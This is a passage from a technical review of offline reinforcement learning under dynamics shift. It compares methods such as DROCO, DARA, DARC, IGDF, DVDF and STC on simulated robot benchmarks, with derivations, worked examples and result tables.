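where $s'$ is the recorded next state and $s'_i$ is the prediction of network $i$. The backup then uses $r + \gamma\,(V(s') - \beta u)$. If the recorded state is worth 50 and the worst prediction is worth 40, the penalty is 10. With $\beta = 1$ the backup uses 40, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it uses 45. Target records keep the ordinary backup. DROCO also uses the Huber loss for source data, which gives very large errors less influence than the usual squared loss.

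DROCO's theory uses the Wasserstein distance to measure shifts by how far they move the next state $s'$. Unlike the total variation sets, a Wasserstein set can contain an altered deterministic simulator. Qiao and colleagues convert the worst environment in the set into the worst state within a fixed distance of $s'$. Strictly, that conversion requires a limit on the largest movement, but the Wasserstein distance limits the average movement, so it allows a small chance that the next state lands far away. In practice, DROCO replaces the set with its seven predictions. Their spread reflects disagreement between networks trained on a small log, which need not match the change the robot later undergoes.

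DROCO still does better in the tests. The table shows normalised scores for HalfCheetah, with expert data from both environments and restricted joints in the source environment. OTDF, another filtering method, uses optimal transport to compare the two logs. Several entries are calculated from the score on the unaltered robot and the percentage loss that Qiao and colleagues report.

| Test | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
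|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered robot | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Easy joint restriction | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
| Easy change of body shape | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Strongest worst-case disturbance | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

OTDF scored higher than DROCO and IGDF on the unaltered robot, but DROCO beat it after every change. The worst-case disturbance replaces each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest value under the method's own value network. On Walker2d, this disturbance reduced DROCO's score from 106.0 to 81.2, or 23%, while OTDF's score fell 56% and IGDF's fell 75%.

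DROCO's performance fell more when the robot's body shape changed than when its joints were restricted. Qiao and colleagues point out that the source log came from a robot with restricted joints and included no changes in shape. OTDF and IGDF were trained on the same log, but they discard or discount the source records least similar to the target. They may therefore discard the records most useful for handling a later joint fault.

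Qiao and colleagues usually tuned $\beta$ for each task, often to a value below 1. When they fixed it at 1, the policies became slightly more robust but scored slightly lower on the unaltered robot.

### Recent tests with larger changes

Studies from 2026 apply similar tests to other kinds of offline learning. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) examines behaviour foundation models, which first learn from a large, general log and can then imitate a new task from a few demonstrations. Its experiments alter gravity, body mass, joint friction, motor strength and other properties of three simulated robots. A version that chooses its behaviour for the worst case outperformed the ordinary one, by a margin that grew steadily with the size of the change. When the robot's body was heavy enough, even an older robust method trained for a single task matched or slightly beat the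 ordinary foundation model.

Similarly, in *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning in general, robust methods as a group did better than standard ones over 273 altered configurations. A group average can hide exceptions such as those Panaganti and colleagues found, where robust training helped with one property of a robot but not another.

Some tests are so hard that they can't be used to compare methods. *GEM* (2026) scales the robots' body masses after training, and in AntMaze every method then scored close to zero, including plain imitation of the logged data. AntMaze gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so a robot that stumbles halfway there earns nothing, the same as one that never moves. The paper rightly treats these scores as uninformative rather than as a failure of any particular algorithm.

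### Narrow data, pessimism or speed

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the fragility of offline policies mainly to narrow data. Every record in D4RL comes from the healthy robot, so even a broad log does not show the effects of a fault. But a dynamics shift also causes a state-action shift, because a faulty motor or a lighter body soon brings the robot into unusual postures and speeds. A broad log may show how to recover from such states, whereas a log from an expert that rarely stumbles contains few examples of recovery.

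The ant results are the best evidence for this explanation. On a healthy robot, the offline methods earned almost the same return with expert data (4,467) as with medium-expert data (4,323). Under the worst-case fault, they earned −1,280 with expert data and 1,459 with the broader medium-expert data. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, too, every method became more robust as the amount of target data grew.

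The HalfCheetah results suggest that speed also matters. The task's reward is mostly for forward speed, and a fast gait leaves less time to correct a misplaced foot. The table lists policies from the tests by Ayabe and colleagues in order of their normal return.

| HalfCheetah policy | No fault | Worst-case fault | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, medium-expert data | 11,729 | 2,273 | 19% |
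| TD3+BC, expert data | 11,713 | 1,227 | 10% |
| BCQ, expert data | 11,414 | 244 | 2% |
| IQL, expert data | 9,316 | 313 | 3% |
| Soft actor-critic, online | 7,664 | 2,841 | 37% |
| TD3, online | 7,076 | 3,713 | 52% |
| PPO, online | 6,822 | 5,985 | 88% |
| TD3+BC, medium data | 5,739 | 3,568 | 62% |
| BCQ, medium data | 5,504 | 3,462 | 63% |
| IQL, medium data | 5,364 | 2,814 | 52% |

All the policies that normally earned more than 9,000 kept less than a fifth of their return, and most of the slower ones kept more than half. The cheetahs trained online were much slower than those trained offline on expert data, so comparing online with offline learning also compares slow gaits with fast ones. Speed doesn't explain the whole difference, because PPO kept far more of its return than TD3 at nearly the same speed. The two top TD3+BC policies were equally fast, and the one trained on broader data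 did better, although returns varied widely between episodes.

The Hopper results also suggest that something besides coverage matters. Ayabe and colleagues grouped the states and actions in each dataset into 100 clusters and found that Hopper's expert and medium data were spread almost equally widely. Yet policies trained on medium data kept 37% of their return under the worst-case fault, compared with 15% for expert data. They interpret these results as supporting the coverage explanation, because the absolute gain from medium data was smaller on Hopper than on the other two robots. But Hopper's returns are much lower to begin with, so its gains could hardly have been as large.

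The evidence that pessimism makes policies fragile is weaker. BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL all keep the policy close to the logged actions, which could stop it from finding a gait that tolerates changes better. But under the same restrictions, cheetahs trained on medium data kept about as much of their return as those trained online. Staying close to the logged actions is therefore not enough to make a policy fragile, though it may be when the log contains only one fast gait. DROCO's stronger penalty made policies slightly more robust, but it penalises uncertain outcomes, not departures from the logged actions. A direct test would vary the strength of the restriction on a single dataset and compare policies that run at the same speed.

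## Experiments that train on data from two environments

In off-dynamics offline experiments, the learner trains on a large log from the source environment and a small log from the target environment, and the experimenters score its policy only in the target. In the previous tests, the robot changed after training, so the learner had no data from the new dynamics.

Later experiments follow the setup that Liu and colleagues used to test DARA. Their target log is a tenth of a D4RL dataset, which is 100,000 transitions for medium data and 200,000 for medium-expert data. For medium-replay data, it is about 20,000 for Hopper and 10,000 for each of the other two robots. The source log has one or two million transitions from an altered robot. In one version, a part of the robot's body has half its normal mass. In the other, random noise of up to 0.05 disturbs one motor command, but the log records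 the command without the noise.

Later studies vary this design. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) changes the size of the D4RL sample and takes its source data from robots with altered joints or body shapes. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a source log of about a million transitions, drawn equally from four altered robots. In such a log, the same action can have four different outcomes, none of which matches the outcome in the target environment.

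### How a wrong record spreads

An algorithm that treats the two logs as one can go wrong, as an invented example shows. A robot earns 10 for reaching a goal, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The direct route takes three steps and a detour takes seven. The direct route is open in the source, but a wall blocks its second step in the target, and a robot that walks into the wall stays where it is. The detour is worth $10 \times 0.9^6 \approx 5.3$ at the start in both environments. The direct route is worth $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$ in the source and nothing in the target.

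Suppose the combined log holds ten source records of the blocked step for every target record. These data imply that the robot passes through the wall with probability 10/11. The far side of the wall is worth 10, and a failed attempt seems to lose only one step, so the Bellman backup gives walking into the wall a value of 8.9. After the next backup, the direct route from the start appears to be worth 8.0. A robot following the resulting policy therefore walks to the wall and stays there.

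Penalizing actions that the data don't cover does not help, because both logs contain the action. Drawing half of each training batch from the target log, as Lyu and colleagues do in ODRL, might reduce the implied chance of passing through the wall to a half, but the direct route's estimated value would still be 7.4. The detour would have a higher estimated value only if target records of the blocked step outnumbered source records by more than five to one.

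Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a two-dimensional map. They collected source data on an open map and target data on the same map with an obstacle. They then trained a policy on both datasets with MPO, which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those with high Q-values. This policy did not adapt to the obstacle. DARA's correction lowers the reward of source transitions that seem unlikely in the target environment. It reduced the Q-values of the blocked moves, and the new policy adapted.

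Liu and colleagues' second illustration uses the simulated ant. One joint in a hind leg can turn 0.52 radians (about 30 degrees) either way in the source, but only 0.26 in the target. A source record in which the joint turns to 0.4 therefore leads to a state the target robot cannot reach. If wide swings produce fast strides, that state has a high value, and the backup raises the value of the actions that lead to it. DARA's correction penalised transitions that took the joint beyond 0.26 and slightly favoured those that kept it within the limit. This shows that the correction can find the affected records, but they did not report a score for an ant trained with it.

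### DARA's four-way comparison

The main experiment compares training on all the target data, on a tenth of it, on that tenth plus the source log, and on the same two logs with corrected source rewards. The table shows normalised scores for CQL when the source robot has the altered mass. The ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Robot and dataset | All target data | A tenth | A tenth plus source | Same, with corrected rewards |
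|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 98.7 | 59.7 ± 34.5 | 53.6 ± 21.2 | 99.7 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 58.0 | 43.0 ± 9.2 | 44.9 ± 2.7 | 59.3 ± 12.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 48.6 | 9.6 ± 5.2 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 3.7 ± 1.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 111.0 | 49.5 ± 26.7 | 63.5 ± 22.5 | 93.3 ± 8.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.2 | 42.9 ± 24.2 | 80.0 ± 1.2 | 81.7 ± 3.1 |

On Hopper's medium-expert data, DARA worked as its designers hoped. The source log made up for the missing target data only after DARA corrected the log's rewards. Adding the uncorrected log lowered the score from 59.7 to 53.6, but given the spread between runs, this drop is too small to count as evidence of negative transfer. Correcting the rewards then raised the score to 99.7, a large enough gain to be convincing.

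On Walker2d's medium data, mixing in the source data without correction almost doubled the score, and the correction brought no further improvement. The altered mass presumably changed the outcomes too little to change which actions were best, so the source data could fill gaps in coverage without training the policy to choose worse actions.

Hopper's medium-replay data show negative transfer with CQL, and the correction hardly helped. CQL did better with 20,000 target transitions alone, a tenth of the target data, than with a million source transitions added, corrected or not. The source log did help BCQ, which scored 9.3 on the same tenth, 28.7 with the source log added and 32.8 with corrected rewards, almost matching its 33.1 with all the target data. The failure therefore depends on how CQL uses the mixture, and a test with one offline method is weak evidence about another.

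Liu and colleagues tested six methods on four datasets for each of these two robots, which makes 48 comparisons. Adding uncorrected source data lowered the score in 17 of them, 13 with Hopper and four with Walker2d. Correcting the rewards raised the mixture's score in 44 of the 48, although by one point or less in 15 of those. But in ten of the 17 cases of negative transfer, the corrected mixture still scored lower than the tenth of the target data alone. Qiao and colleagues also warn that simply merging the logs can make the policy diverge.

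The scores for training on all the target data are an unreliable upper bound, because Liu and colleagues took them from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. For BRAC-p, which penalises departures from the behaviour policy, the published score on Hopper's medium-expert data is 1.9, while their own run on a tenth of those data scored 34.5. Adding the other nine tenths of a dataset with so much expert data should not lower the score that much, so the two figures probably reflect different implementations or settings. Comparisons among the other three columns are more reliable.

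In the joint-noise tests, the source differs from the target by a small random disturbance that averages to zero, and mixing the two datasets without correction often worked well. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, adding the source data raised CQL's score from 46.8 to 109.9, and the correction raised it further to 116.5. But on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, adding the source data raised the score only from −3.3 to 7.7, and the correction lowered it to 1.7.

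The researchers also tried a simpler alternative, training on the source log first and then on the target log. With the same tenth of the target data, DARA scored higher than this fine-tuning in 67 of 80 comparisons. One exception was Hopper's random data, on which CQL scored 31.6 with fine-tuning and 10.4 with DARA.

### Deriving the reward correction

DARA's correction comes from the online method DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers). *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced DARC for a learner that practises in a live source environment and only occasionally acts in the target. Its motivating example is a driver who has learned to drive aggressively on a dry racetrack and then encounters an icy road. DARC lets the learner practise on the dry track but penalises it for manoeuvres that would turn out differently on ice.

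The derivation compares the probability of a whole trajectory in the two environments. For a policy $\pi$, a trajectory $\tau$ has probability

$$P'(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,T'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

in the source. Its probability $P(\tau)$ in the target is the same product with $T$ in place of $T'$. Liu and colleagues give each trajectory a weight of $\exp(\sum_t r_t/\eta)$, so that trajectories with high returns count for more. The constant $\eta$ controls how much more. The policy should make the average weight in the target as large as possible. Since the data come mostly from the source, they rewrite this average as one over source trajectories:

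$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P}\left[e^{\sum_t r_t/\eta}\right] = \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P'}\left[\frac{P(\tau)}{P'(\tau)}\,e^{\sum_t r_t/\eta}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P'}\left[\sum_t \frac{r_t}{\eta} + \log\frac{P(\tau)}{P'(\tau)}\right]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. In the ratio $P(\tau)/P'(\tau)$, the starting-state and policy terms cancel, leaving only the dynamics. Multiplying by $\eta$ gives a quantity to maximise on source data:

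$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P'}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t - \eta \log\frac{T'(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\right)\right]$$

This is an ordinary return in which each source transition earns $r - \eta\,\Delta r$ instead of $r$. Here $\Delta r = \log(T'/T)$, where $T'$ and $T$ are the transition's probabilities in the source and target environments. The change lowers the reward for transitions that are more likely in the source, raises it for those more likely in the target, and leaves it the same when the probabilities are equal. Target transitions keep their original rewards. For problems with no fixed end, Liu and colleagues add the usual discount factor. Any offline method can then train on the two datasets together.

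Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same term differently, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trajectories the policy produces in the source and an ideal set of high-reward trajectories in the target. Their objective also includes a bonus for randomness in the policy.

### Estimating the ratio with two classifiers

Neither $T'$ nor $T$ is known, and learning a full model of each would be difficult for a complicated robot. DARC and DARA estimate only their ratio, using two classifiers that guess which environment a record came from. One classifier, $q_{sas}$, uses the state, action and next state. The other, $q_{sa}$, uses only the state and action. By Bayes' rule,

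$$T'(s'|s,a) = \frac{p(\text{source}|s,a,s')\;p(s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}|s,a)\;p(s,a)}$$

and the same equation holds for $T$ with "target" in place of "source". Dividing one by the other cancels $p(s,a,s')$ and $p(s,a)$, which leaves

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{q_{sas}(\text{source}|s,a,s')}{q_{sas}(\text{target}|s,a,s')} - \log\frac{q_{sa}(\text{source}|s,a)}{q_{sa}(\text{target}|s,a)}$$

The second term removes differences unrelated to the dynamics, such as differences in log size or between the behaviour policies. For example, suppose the robot with two gaits made 1,000 fast crossings in the source log and 20 in the target log, and stayed upright in 900 of the source crossings and 10 of the target crossings. A perfect classifier would give odds of 90 to 1 that an upright fast crossing came from the source. The odds for any fast crossing are already 50 to 1, because the source log contains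 50 times as many. The difference, $\log 90 - \log 50 = 0.59$, equals $\log(0.9/0.5)$, the correct log ratio for staying upright.

The classifiers need no rewards from the target environment, which Liu and colleagues also took advantage of with a real four-legged robot. They also tried estimating $\Delta r$ from learned models of the two environments. On Hopper, the two approaches gave broadly similar results. CQL scored 107.3 with the models and 99.7 with the classifiers on medium-expert data, and 45.9 and 59.3 respectively on medium data.

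Importance weighting uses the same ratio but keeps each source reward and weights the transition by $T/T'$ in training. Eysenbach and colleagues found that it performed poorly and noted that such weights are often numerically unstable. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Hopper, importance weighting usually scored lower than DARA, although with CQL on medium-expert data the gap (87.8 against 99.7) was smaller than the spread between runs.

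### What the penalty measures

The correction penalizes unfamiliar dynamics but does not estimate how much value the policy would lose. For example, the fast gait's expected reward falls from 9 to 5 on the slippery floor, so an exact correction would subtract 4. DARA subtracts $0.59\eta$ for each upright crossing and adds $1.61\eta$ for each fall, because falls are more common in the target. The average penalty over the source log is $0.37\eta$.

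With $\eta = 1$, the fast gait would appear to be worth about 8.6, above the slow gait's 6. The policy would switch to the slow gait only if $\eta$ were above about 8. No formula based on the transition probabilities alone could set $\eta$ correctly for every task, because the loss from a fall depends on the rewards. If a fall also broke the robot, the loss would be far greater, but the log ratio would be the same.

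Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1 in all their simulated tasks. On Hopper's medium-expert data, CQL scored 53.6 without a correction, 65.3 with $\eta$ at 0.05, 99.7 at 0.1, 60.5 at 0.2 and 75.9 at 0.5. An $\eta$ of 0.1 was best or tied for best in 16 of the 24 combinations of method and dataset they tested on Hopper. The correction helps at several settings, but the score of 99.7 is partly due to a favourable choice of $\eta$, which would normally require trials in the target environment to find.

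### Transitions that cannot happen in the target

The log ratio becomes infinite when a source transition is impossible in the target. In a deterministic simulator, this happens whenever the two environments produce even slightly different next states. Under a change of mass, the formula taken literally would therefore rule out almost every source transition, and the lower bound it is derived from would be minus infinity.

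In practice, the classifiers are smooth functions and rarely give a probability of exactly 0 or 1. DARA also limits $\Delta r$ to between −10 and 10, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the penalty for a transition cannot exceed 1. This limit can make the penalty too small. In the example with the wall, subtracting 1 for the impossible step would lower the source value of the direct route from 8.1 to 7.2, which is still more than the detour's 5.3. The penalty would have to exceed 3.1 for the detour to have the higher value. The limit also affects robots differently, since an expert earns a reward of about 3 per step in Hopper and 12 in HalfCheetah.

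DARC's implementation adds random noise to the classifiers' inputs, so the distributions of two slightly different next states overlap and the ratio becomes finite. In the simplest case, where the noise affects only the next state and has standard deviation $\sigma$, a displacement of $\delta$ gives an average log ratio of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. A displacement of $0.1\sigma$ has almost no effect, while one of $3\sigma$ gives 4.5. The correction now grows with the displacement, which is better than treating every change as infinite, but it still does not depend on whether the displaced robot is about to fall over.

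The exact ratio is therefore least useful under deterministic dynamics, which Liu and colleagues assume in their analysis. Their experiments with joint noise break that assumption because the same recorded action can lead to different next states. The practical method can still run, since the derivation of the reward correction does not need determinism.

### When target records are few

A classifier can memorise a small target log instead of learning how the environments differ. Eysenbach and colleagues add noise to the classifier's inputs partly to prevent this. Liu and colleagues tested DARA's correction with smaller target logs and all the source data. The table gives their scores on medium-expert data.

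| Robot and method | 10% of target data | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, BCQ | 84.2 | 65.1 | 55.6 |
| Hopper, CQL | 99.7 | 52.3 | 38.5 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 57.2 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Walker2d, CQL | 93.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Every score fell when the target log shrank from 200,000 transitions to 100,000, and CQL on Walker2d lost its entire score. The smaller logs may have made the classifiers less accurate, but they also left the policy with fewer correct records to learn from, and these scores do not show which mattered more. Even the smallest log here is four times the size of ODRL's target logs for its robots.

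### When the best target behaviour is rare in the source

Eysenbach and colleagues assume that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source, because a correction can make a bad source transition less attractive but cannot supply a good one that the source lacks. The source may allow transitions that the target does not, so it can lack a wall that the target has, but it cannot have an extra one.

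DARC's guarantee also requires the target's best policy to earn a return in the source within $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of its return in the target. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, including the bonus for randomness. DARC's policy then falls short of the best target policy by at most $4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. This bound is loose, since for $\epsilon = 0.02$ it allows a shortfall of 40% of $R_{\max}$.

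The requirement can fail when the target robot has a weak motor. That robot needs stronger commands, which overshoot on a healthy source robot. The best target policy therefore performs badly on the source robot, and a log from a skilled source policy will hardly contain its behaviour. DARA could penalise the usual commands, but the source log would contain nothing better to replace them.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, found a further problem with DARC. They disabled one motor of the simulated ant in the source and left the target robot intact. After training, DARC's policy earned a much lower return in the target than in the source. They explain that DARC makes the policy's trajectories in the source resemble the best ones in the target, but the same policy produces different trajectories under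 the target's dynamics. More training or more target data did not solve this.

The ant test is hard for DARC because an intact robot can make movements that a robot with a dead motor cannot, which breaks DARC's assumption about possible transitions. But the explanation applies more widely, and Guo and colleagues also report losses for other robots. To remedy this, they train a second policy to reproduce the sequence of states instead of the actions, and this method requires a live source environment.

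An offline learner has one advantage here, because it also trains directly on the target log. Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing their map, so that the source had the obstacle and the target was open. The source log held 100,000 random transitions, none of them through the obstacle. With no target data, DARA did not find the short route. As the target log grew from 1,000 to 10,000 random transitions, the policy gradually learned it. The target log can supply behaviour that the source log lacks, if the policy that collected the target log happened to try it.

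### What ODRL found, and in which setting

Lyu and colleagues compared many methods on ODRL, including DARC and DARA, but drew their main conclusions from runs in which the learner could interact with at least one environment. In the table, "log" means the learner had only a fixed dataset from that environment.

| Finding | Source | Target | Tasks in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method leads everywhere | Live | Live | 24 |
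| Plain mixing often does well | Live | Live | 24 |
| Better source data need not help | Log | Live | 2 |
| A larger shift need not be harder | Live | Log | 2 |
| Source scores do not predict target scores | Live | Live in one task, log in the other | 2 |

The learner took a million steps in the source environment and 100,000 in the target environment, on 16 tasks with the ant or Walker2d, four mazes and four tasks with the robot hand. PAR, which penalises source transitions that do not fit a representation learned from target data, performed best with the walking robots but failed with the hand. DARC and a version of soft actor-critic with importance weights did comparatively well with the hand. No method achieved a meaningful return in the mazes. Ordinary soft actor-critic, trained on both sets of transitions without any correction, did well on many tasks.

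That last result is less surprising given that the learner could interact with the target environment. If its policy walks into a wall there, the failure goes into the training data and later policies can learn from it, whereas an offline policy gets no such feedback. The learner also collected 20 times as many target transitions as there are in ODRL's fixed logs for these robots.

Lyu and colleagues tested how the quality of source data affects learning. They used D4RL logs from the ant and Walker2d as source data, and let the learner act in a target environment with five times the gravity or half the friction. Expert data did not reliably beat medium or medium-replay data, and in further tests it often did worse, perhaps because expert logs have narrow coverage. Training on a plain mixture of source and target data again did well on some tasks, sometimes better than methods designed for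 a dynamics shift.

The evidence about the size of the shift comes mainly from a simulated ant whose ankles could turn through only 8 degrees instead of 40. Almost every method scored well, although this is the hardest of ODRL's three levels for that joint. Normalised scores may exaggerate how easy the task was if the reference expert with stiff ankles is weak. The result still agrees with the theory, in which the loss depends on the value of the changed outcomes as well as the size of the change.

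The researchers tracked each policy's return in both environments during training. VGDF, which selects source transitions by their estimated value in the target, did well in the target ant task but poorly in the source. DARC showed the opposite pattern. Tests in the source alone are therefore not a reliable way to choose a policy for the target. The experiment covered only two tasks, too few to show how often the source and target rankings of policies disagree.

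The fully offline results, in the appendix, cover an ant with half or five times the normal friction and Walker2d with a moderate or severe restriction of its foot joints. Lyu and colleagues trained IQL and TD3+BC on plain mixtures of the two datasets and compared them with DARA and with BOSA, which restricts both actions and transitions to those that the data support. They kept one dataset at medium quality and varied the quality of the other.

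Several of the earlier findings held up. IQL and TD3+BC beat DARA and BOSA on some tasks. This version of DARA is IQL with corrected source rewards, so the correction probably lowered DARA's scores on the tasks where IQL did better. Expert data did not always help. With five times the normal friction, the ant scored lower under IQL and BOSA when one of the logs came from an expert. Random target data gave poor results throughout.

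Lyu and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for each method and acknowledge that this may explain some of the weak scores. For example, they kept DARA's penalty weight at 0.1, the value that Liu and colleagues had used with different robots and much more target data. The appendix also covers only 20 of ODRL's 1,440 possible fully offline locomotion experiments, so it can show that reward correction sometimes fails, but not how often.

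## Methods that select, correct or model source data

DARA keeps every source record and lowers the rewards of those that seem unlikely in the target environment. Later methods discard records, rewrite them, weight their Bellman backups, or learn a model of the target environment and use it to generate new records. Most of these methods build on IQL, so the baseline is plain mixing, which trains IQL on the merged logs without correction.

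### Choosing records that resemble the target

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced IGDF, which scores each source record by how plausible its next state would be in the target. The score is

$$h(s,a,s') = \exp\left(\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s')\right)$$

where two neural networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, turn the state-action pair and the next state into vectors. To train them, IGDF takes a state and action from the target log and mixes the next state that really followed, $s'_{\text{tar}}$, with a set $N$ of next states from the source log. The networks learn to give the real one the highest score by minimising

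$$-\log \frac{h(s,a,s'_{\text{tar}})}{h(s,a,s'_{\text{tar}}) + \sum_{s'\in N} h(s,a,s')}$$

If the real next state scores 8 and two others score 1 each, the loss is $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22. If all three score the same, the loss is 1.10.

During policy training, IGDF scores the source records in each batch, typically keeps the top quarter, and weights their backups by score. Wen and colleagues report that IGDF with 10% of the target data reached 89.2% of the performance of leading methods with all the target data.

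The negative examples may be too easy to reject, because they are next states drawn from any moment of the source robot's movement. If the robot is in mid-stride, for example, the networks can easily rule out a next state in which it is lying on its side. They can therefore reach a low loss without learning to detect the small differences that a stiffer joint makes.

OTDF compares whole records. It joins the state, action and next state into one vector $u$ and uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of points into another. Each source record carries an equal share of weight, and OTDF looks for the plan $\mu$ that moves all the weight onto target records at the lowest total cost:

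$$\min_{\mu} \sum_{i,j} \mu_{ij}\, C(u_i, u'_j)$$

The cost $C$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A source record's share of the total cost measures its distance from the target data. OTDF drops the most distant fifth of each batch and gives more distant records less weight among the rest. An extra term keeps the policy close to the actions in the target log.

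This distance mixes dynamics shift with state-action shift. A source record whose outcome exactly matches the target dynamics still gets a large distance if the small target log contains no similar states, even though these are the records that could improve coverage. DARA uses its second classifier to remove the effect of state-action shift.

BOSA trains a model of the target dynamics and excludes a source transition from the Bellman backup if the model gives its next state too low a probability. LoDADA groups similar transitions and judges the source data against the target data one group at a time.

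In later tests, IGDF and OTDF did only slightly better than plain mixing when target data were fairly plentiful. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (December 2025) reran both on 40 tasks with a tenth of the D4RL data as target data. Plain mixing averaged 49.0, IGDF 50.4 and OTDF 50.7.

### Choosing records that are also worth learning from

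The same paper argues that source data should not be selected by similarity alone, and demonstrates this with Hopper. Half of the source log came from random actions on the standard robot, so its dynamics matched the target exactly but its behaviour was poor. The other half came from an expert policy controlling a robot with an enlarged head. IGDF selected only random records, and its policy scored 39. DVDF, the paper's own method, selected records of both kinds and scored 67. A version that selected by value alone scored between the two.

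DVDF first trains a policy on the source log with sparse Q-learning, an offline method related to IQL. This gives an estimate of each action's advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which says how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. DVDF rescales the advantage to lie between 0 and 1 and combines it with a similarity score:

$$g(s,a,s') = \lambda\, h(s,a,s') + (1-\lambda)\, \text{Norm}(A(s,a))$$

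With $\lambda = 0.7$, a record with a similarity of 0.9 and an advantage of 0.1 scores 0.66. A record with a similarity of 0.6 and an advantage of 0.9 scores 0.69, so it ranks higher. DVDF keeps the top half of each source batch and weights the backups by $g$. The similarity score can come from IGDF or OTDF, so DVDF can be added to either.

The main tests used the DARA design, with standard robots as the target. The source logs held about a million transitions from robots with nearly immovable joints or altered body parts. The averages below cover 40 tasks with five training runs each, and are recalculated from the individual task scores because several of the paper's printed totals do not match those scores.

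| Method | A tenth of D4RL as target log | 5,000 target transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing (IQL) | 49.0 | 11.8 |
| DARA | 49.2 | 10.4 |
| IGDF | 50.4 | 13.2 |
| DVDF with IGDF | 58.4 | 15.8 |
| OTDF | 50.7 | 14.0 |
| DVDF with OTDF | 58.8 | 16.6 |

DVDF's gains were largest with good source data. On Hopper's medium-expert data with restricted joints in the source, plain mixing scored 12.5, IGDF 11.6 and DVDF with IGDF 60.2. On HalfCheetah's medium data in the same series, all three scored about 45. With only 5,000 target transitions, every method did badly, and the choice of method affected scores far less than the reduction in target data.

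In the main comparison, DVDF differs from IGDF both in using a value term and in keeping half of each source batch instead of a quarter. A separate experiment, which varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on four tasks with ten runs each, is more informative about the value term. Intermediate values gave the best results. The advantage has no influence at $\lambda = 1$, so the gain does not come only from keeping more data. In another test, advantages from sparse Q-learning gave better policies than advantages from IQL, which overestimated them. The extra training more than doubles the running time, from about five and a half hours for plain mixing to nearly twelve.

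DVDF estimates advantage in the source environment, which limits where the method can help. In the two-gait example, the fast gait has the higher advantage on the dry floor, so the value term favours the gait that fails on the slippery floor. Only the similarity score can counteract this. The method suits shifts that leave good behaviour much the same, as seems true of many of the altered robots in these tests.

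### Rewriting the recorded action

Selection discards records that might be useful if corrected. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, STC, that keeps the recorded states and changes the action. If a source record shows a robot moving from $s$ to $s'$, STC looks for the action that would produce the same movement in the target.

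1. An inverse model learns from the target log to predict the action from $s$ and $s'$. STC applies it to each source record and obtains a new action $\hat a$.
2. A reward model, also trained on the target log, estimates how the reward changes with the action. The new reward is $\hat r = r + \alpha\,\nabla_a r(s,a)^\top(\hat a - a)$, with $\alpha = 0.5$.
3. A forward model predicts the next state in the target, once for the old action and once for the new one. STC accepts the correction if the new action's squared error is less than $\lambda$ times the old action's. Otherwise it keeps the original record.

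A weak motor shows why this can work. If the target's motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque, the inverse model should replace a recorded command of 1 with about 1.43, so that the weak motor produces the same movement. Ayabe and colleagues changed such commands in the wrong direction because they had no data from a faulty robot. With STC, the right direction can be learned from the target log.

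But some records have no suitable action. If the motor cannot accept a command above 1, the weak robot cannot reproduce a movement that needs a larger one. Changed gravity causes a similar problem, because a robot's joints cannot alter how fast its centre of mass falls while it is airborne. The paper's bound on the remaining difference from the target is the original shift plus the inverse model's error. This is no tighter than the bound on uncorrected data, so it does not show how much correction helps.

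The acceptance test is also weaker than the name "selective" suggests. Yan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 or 5 depending on the task. When $\lambda$ is 5, STC accepts a new action even if its prediction error is four times the old action's.

The STC experiments follow ODRL, with D4RL as the source data, 5,000 target transitions and five runs per task. Over 24 tasks with halved gravity or changed body shape, STC averaged 43.6, against 28.2 for plain mixing, 27.5 for IGDF and 34.1 for OTDF. STC had the best score on 18 of the 24 tasks. With halved friction, the methods scored nearly the same. STC averaged 56.3 over 12 tasks and plain mixing averaged 53.1, but about half of that lead came from a single Hopper task where STC's runs had a standard deviation of 26 points.

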